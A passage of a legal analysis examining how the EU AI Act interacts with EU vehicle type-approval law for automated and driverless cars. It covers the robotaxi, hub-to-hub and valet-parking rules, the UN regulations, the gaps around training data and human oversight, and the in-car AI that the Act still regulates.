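According to Recital 42, lawmakers set the machinery deadline to avoid a legal gap when the high-risk rules start to apply. Machinery makers were due to come under those rules directly, so moving them to Section B without a replacement would have removed protection that the EU had already promised. Carmakers were never due to come under those rules, which may be why lawmakers set no deadline for cars. Without one, the legal gap for cars can last indefinitely.

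The looser wording for cars is unlikely to be an oversight. In the same amendment, the European Parliament and Council also revised the EU's aviation law, another Section B act, because the 2024 text had not covered some of the Commission's powers to write aviation rules. They added a clause to seven more articles of that law, each time with the wording that the high-risk requirements "shall be taken into account", and reserved the stricter wording for machinery. They left car law unchanged, although some of the Commission's powers under it, such as those over emergency braking in ordinary cars, still lack such a clause.

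Recital 27 is worded more firmly than the clauses in car law, but it creates no duty and sets no date. It states that the Section B laws "will, in due course, incorporate requirements corresponding to" Articles 8 to 15, which, read alone, implies that all of those requirements will reach cars in some form. The recital explains Article 60a, whereas the duty to take the requirements into account comes from Articles 107 and 109, whose wording the amendment did not change.

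The recital records the result lawmakers expected, so it would still help anyone challenging the Commission for reading the requirements and then leaving them all out. It is much less useful to a manufacturer designing a car for 2028, who needs to know which requirements will apply and when they will start.

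## The rules for an automated car in December 2026

A company that wants to put driverless cars on EU roads in December 2026 mainly follows *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which is older than the AI Act. It sets the specifications for the automated driving system, the hardware and software that together do all the driving within certain operating conditions. The manufacturer chooses those conditions, such as the area, weather and time of day, and the system must recognise when it is about to leave them.

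The regulation covers three uses:

- carrying passengers or goods within a predefined area, as a robotaxi or shuttle does;
- carrying them along a predefined route with fixed start and end points ("hub-to-hub");
- automated valet parking.

A private car that drives itself wherever its owner likes is not on the list. Member states also keep the right to regulate traffic and local transport services, so a robotaxi company with an EU approval may still need permission from the country where it wants to operate.

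The driving system must obey local traffic rules and give the highest priority to protecting human life. If it cannot avoid endangering someone, it must not weigh people by their personal characteristics or put its passengers' lives above those of people outside. When it can no longer drive, it must bring the vehicle to a safe stop, and passengers must be able to request such a stop. Overall, the vehicle must be no riskier than a human-driven one in a comparable service. A footnote gives one death per ten million hours of operation as an indicative target, though a manufacturer may justify another measure.

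Some requirements are far more exact than anything in the AI Act. If another vehicle cuts in, the driving system must avoid a crash whenever the time to collision is longer than

v/(2b) + r + t/2

Here v is the speed at which the car is closing in on the other vehicle, b is the car's braking rate (6 m/s²), r is the delay before it starts to brake (0.1 seconds) and t is the time the brakes take to reach full force (0.3 seconds). At a closing speed of 40 km/h, the threshold is 1.18 seconds. For a shuttle with standing passengers, it rises to 2.47 seconds, mainly because b is then only 2.4 m/s². The rule applies only if the other vehicle was visible for at least 0.72 seconds before it cut in.

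### How an authority checks the driving system

The manufacturer needs a certificate for its safety management system, which consists of the processes, training and tools it uses to keep the driving system safe from design to decommissioning. The approval authority audits the safety management system and issues a certificate for up to three years. It must withdraw the certificate if it finds major failings that the manufacturer doesn't fix immediately, and the vehicle type can then lose its approval. The manufacturer was already responsible for its suppliers' safety management, and the European Commission's March 2026 amendment extended that responsibility to any organisation that helps to develop, build or deploy the driving system.

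The authority also assesses the manufacturer's case that this vehicle is safe. The manufacturer has to explain the software architecture, show how it arrived at the system's driving logic and analyse what could go wrong. It may keep its most confidential analysis on its own premises, where inspectors can read it. The assessors must know two industry standards, ISO 26262, which covers malfunctions, and ISO/PAS 21448, which covers hazards that arise without a malfunction, such as a camera missing a pedestrian in fog. Much of this assessment depends on judgement. The European Commission (2025) has published a guide to interpreting the requirements, written by officials and outside experts.

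The authority or its technical service then carries out or witnesses tests on a track and on real roads. It chooses the speeds and positions, and can introduce faults. Simulation can supplement these tests but can't replace them. In one test, the car in front swerves away and reveals a stationary obstacle. In another, the vehicle turns right across the path of a cyclist. The vehicle also has to show that it won't brake hard for something harmless, like a manhole lid.

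Once the vehicles are on the road, the manufacturer must notify the authorities and the Commission without delay of any serious crash that occurs with the driving system engaged. It has one month to report certain other problems, such as a vehicle driving outside its permitted conditions, and must file a performance report every year. Manufacturers of driverless cars had to report incidents before the AI Act existed.

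### The limit of 1,500 vehicles

Driverless vehicles first entered the EU market through a scheme for small series, which exempts them from some ordinary vehicle rules but caps registrations at 1,500 per type per year across the EU. According to a recital on EUR-Lex, the aim was a "progressive but quick introduction of the technology". In 2022 the Commission planned to adopt the requirements for unlimited production by July 2024.

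The European Commission's delegated regulation of March 2026, which entered into force on 22 June, lifted the limit for valet parking. The March implementing act describes this as a start, and neither act removes the limit for robotaxis, shuttles or hub-to-hub trucks. Valet parking came first partly because UN rules on steering and braking by then accommodated it.

In return, a car that parks itself faces stricter rules in some respects. It may not exceed 30 km/h, and it must avoid every collision with a road user or obstacle in its path, instead of applying the cut-in formula. The manufacturer alone is responsible for meeting these requirements, even if another company runs the system in the car park.

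### The UN regulations behind EU approval

The World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, a UN body in Geneva, adopts the UN regulations that EU vehicle law draws on. The three relevant to automated cars differ in what they require of the person in the driver's seat.

**UN Regulation 157** covers automated lane keeping systems, such as Mercedes-Benz's Drive Pilot, which drive the car on motorways or similar roads. The driver may stop watching the road but has to take over when asked. The Commission left cars with these systems out of the 2022 regulation because it intended to cover them by referring to the UN rules. In December 2024 Mercedes-Benz announced that Germany's vehicle authority, the KBA, had approved a version of Drive Pilot that can drive at up to 95 km/h.

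**UN Regulation 171** covers driver assistance systems. These may steer, brake and accelerate, but the driver must supervise them throughout. Carmakers don't have to fit such a system, but any they fit must comply. The delegated regulation that allowed unlimited production for valet parking also allowed it for cars with these systems. EU law doesn't class these cars as "automated vehicles", whatever their advertising says, so the AI clause in Article 11 of the General Safety Regulation doesn't cover them.

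**UN Regulation 185** covers automated driving systems, including fully driverless ones. UNECE adopted it on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). Like the EU regulation, it requires a safety management system and a documented argument that the vehicle is safe. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) also mentions a shared method for validating vehicles, which should spare manufacturers from having to meet different rules in each country. The regulation applies to passenger and goods vehicles of every size and to two categories of light vehicle, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026).

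Regulation 185 does not apply yet. Under the UN agreement, countries have six months from notification to object, and that period cannot end before late December 2026. A regulation then takes effect on the date given in its text, except in countries that have objected or have opted not to apply it from that date (United Nations, 2026). Other vehicle rules also need changing, since many are based on the assumption that someone is driving. By June 2026, experts had submitted 92 proposals to amend 88 regulations, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Regulatory fitness for Automated Driving Systems* (2026).

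How the Commission brings Regulation 185 into EU law will affect the AI Act's role. If it writes the content into an implementing act under Article 11(2) of the General Safety Regulation, Article 11(3) requires it to take the AI Act's requirements into account. If it only adds a reference to the UN text in that regulation's Annex I, as it intended for Regulation 157, Article 11(3) doesn't apply. Only the weaker clause in the Type-Approval Regulation could then apply, and only if the Commission also updates the list of requirements there. It would be hard to add much at that stage anyway, because countries outside the EU, which the AI Act doesn't bind, helped negotiate the UN text.

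### What vehicle law already covers

The table compares the AI Act's high-risk requirements with the 2022 regulation as amended in March 2026.

| AI Act | Closest rule for driverless vehicles | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| **Article 8:** compliance in light of purpose and the state of the art | Safety targets for the declared operating conditions, which take account of the state of the art | Little |
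| **Article 9:** risk management | Safety management system and hazard analysis | Risks to fundamental rights |
| **Article 10:** data quality | A duty to document data processing if the system keeps learning | Any standard for the data that trained the driving software |
| **Article 11:** technical documentation | Documentation that the authority keeps for ten years after production ends | A description of the training data |
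| **Article 12:** logging | A record of 17 kinds of event, with time, place and software version | Little |
| **Article 13:** instructions | An operating manual for owners, operators, passengers and authorities | A duty to state the system's accuracy |
| **Article 14:** human oversight | Passengers can request a stop; an operator on board or at a distance can intervene if the safety concept includes one | A general duty to have someone oversee the system |
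| **Article 15:** accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | Numerical limits, scenario tests and UN cybersecurity rules | Specific rules on poisoned training data or inputs designed to fool a model |

Training data is the largest gap. The regulation's detailed rules on data quality concern simulators. A manufacturer that uses simulation as evidence must document the data behind it, show that the data cover what the simulator is meant to reproduce, and estimate how errors affect the results. It doesn't have to do this for the data used to train the car to drive.

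In situations that the authority tests directly, a manufacturer has a good argument that only the car's behaviour matters. But the regulation lists wheelchair users among the road users that a system may have to detect, while its minimum tests use dummy pedestrians, cyclists, motorcycles and cars. If the training images contained hardly any wheelchairs, the car might pass all of these tests and still fail to recognise one on the road. The authority can add a wheelchair test, and the manufacturer has to show that the vehicle is safe in untested conditions too. A rule like Article 10 would also require the manufacturer to look for such gaps in the training images, even if nobody had yet thought of a wheelchair test.

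Vehicle law and the AI Act have different rules on human oversight. Under vehicle law, a remote operator may ask the vehicle to stop, or confirm a manoeuvre that the vehicle proposes while stationary, but may not drive it. A manufacturer can also design a vehicle that needs no operator. If the Commission copied Article 14 of the AI Act into vehicle law unchanged, it would have to revisit these rules.

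### Changes since July 2026

None of the rules in the table result from the AI Act's clauses on car law. The consolidated version of the 2022 regulation dates from 24 March 2026, before the Commission's duty to take the AI requirements into account began on 27 July. The duty applies to any amendment adopted since then under Article 11(2), including one that adds a new use or rewrites the safety requirements for robotaxis.

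Parliament and the Council are working on a wider revision of car law. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), published on 16 December 2025, would amend the Type-Approval Regulation and the General Safety Regulation, the two laws that contain the AI clauses. The European Parliament's *Simplification of technical requirements and testing procedures for motor vehicles* describes the aim as removing overlaps and unnecessary complexity while keeping road safety high.

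Parliament's environment, internal market and transport committees backed a version of it on 4 November 2026, by 105 votes to 39 with 21 abstentions. The draft would require member states to recognise each other's authorisations for testing and deploying automated vehicles, subject to common minimum requirements, according to The Brussels Times' *EU lawmakers back draft rules to boost electric cars and sharpen safety* (2026). This would make it easier for a robotaxi company that now needs permission country by country. None of the changes the newspaper describes concerns the AI Act's requirements. Parliament was due to vote on its negotiating mandate in December, before talks with the governments.

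### The AI in and around cars that the Act does reach

The AI Act is still relevant to cars, because a modern car contains plenty of AI that the exclusion in Article 2(2) doesn't cover. The companies that run fleets and roads also use AI that falls outside the exclusion.

A **voice assistant** that finds restaurants or plays music is not a safety component. Under Article 50, which has applied since 2 August 2026, its provider must design it so that people know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious. The provider must also mark synthetic speech as artificial in a form that machines can detect. If a carmaker sells the assistant under its own name, the carmaker is the provider.

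Annex III lists emotion recognition as a high-risk use in its own right. An assistant that also guesses the driver's mood from their face or voice, for example to play calming music when the driver is angry, could therefore be subject to the full high-risk duties from 2 December 2027. The AI Act would then directly regulate the training data for the music feature but not for the software that steers the car.

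The assistant may run on a **general-purpose model**, such as a large language model bought from an AI company. The Act regulates these models separately from the systems built on them. The model's provider must document it, give the carmaker the information needed to integrate it, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content (providers of open-source models are exempt from some of these duties). Providers of the most powerful models have further safety and security duties. Article 2(2) limits the rules for AI *systems*, so the model's provider should keep its duties even if the carmaker builds the model into the driving software. A model that can only drive is too specialised to count as general-purpose.

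AI used in **traffic management** falls under point 2 of Annex III if it is a safety component. Software that controls junction signals and could give two streams of traffic a green light at once is a clear case. Its supplier and the road authority using it must meet the high-risk duties from the same date in December 2027. A navigation app that suggests a quieter route is not a safety component, and neither is the software a robotaxi company uses to choose which car to send to a customer.

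**Professional drivers** come under point 4 of Annex III, which covers AI that monitors or evaluates workers, or allocates tasks based on their behaviour. A delivery company that scores its drivers on harsh braking, or a ride-hailing platform that gives better trips to those with higher scores, uses high-risk AI. The employer must tell the workers and their representatives before using such a system. Point 4 can still apply when the car has no driver, because a robotaxi company that uses AI to rate its remote operators is also monitoring workers.

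Article 5(1)(f) of the AI Act bans AI that infers people's emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons. Recital 18 treats fatigue as a physical state rather than an emotion, and gives the detection of tired drivers as an example. A haulage company may therefore use a cabin camera to detect that its drivers are falling asleep, but not to judge whether they are bored or resentful. In vehicle law, Recital 10 of the General Safety Regulation, reproduced by Lexaris, states that drowsiness and distraction warnings should work without biometric information, including facial recognition.

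### Does "only" switch off Articles 5 and 50?

Under Article 2(2), "only" certain provisions apply to high-risk systems in vehicles, and the list includes neither the bans in Article 5 nor the transparency duties in Article 50. Read literally, this means that neither applies to the driving software. Squire Patton Boggs's conclusion fits this reading, as does Holistic AI's advice, which limits the transparency check to in-car AI outside vehicle law. Freeman's warning of EUR 35 million fines suggests otherwise, because it makes sense only if the bans in Article 5 bind carmakers. However, the bans could cover carmakers' other AI without covering the driving software.

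A better argument against the literal reading is the purpose of the exclusion. Lawmakers wanted to keep vehicle approval and its authorities intact, and a ban on manipulating people, for example, doesn't interfere with either. The Commission also isn't required to write the bans into vehicle rules, so the literal reading leaves a gap that lawmakers probably didn't intend. But when they rewrote the list in July 2026, they added several articles and still left out 5 and 50. The literal reading is hard to dispute for Article 50, though a court might be more reluctant to accept it for Article 5.

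The answer makes little practical difference for now. Article 50 doesn't require telling people about an AI system when it is obvious, and a passenger in a car with nobody at the wheel can see that a machine is driving. Article 5(1)(f) exempts emotion recognition used for safety reasons. The difficult case is a camera that checks whether a bus driver is fit to take over and also sends the employer a report on the driver's mood. The report serves a different purpose from the safety check, so the sounder view is that it is a separate use of AI, which Article 2(2) doesn't exempt.
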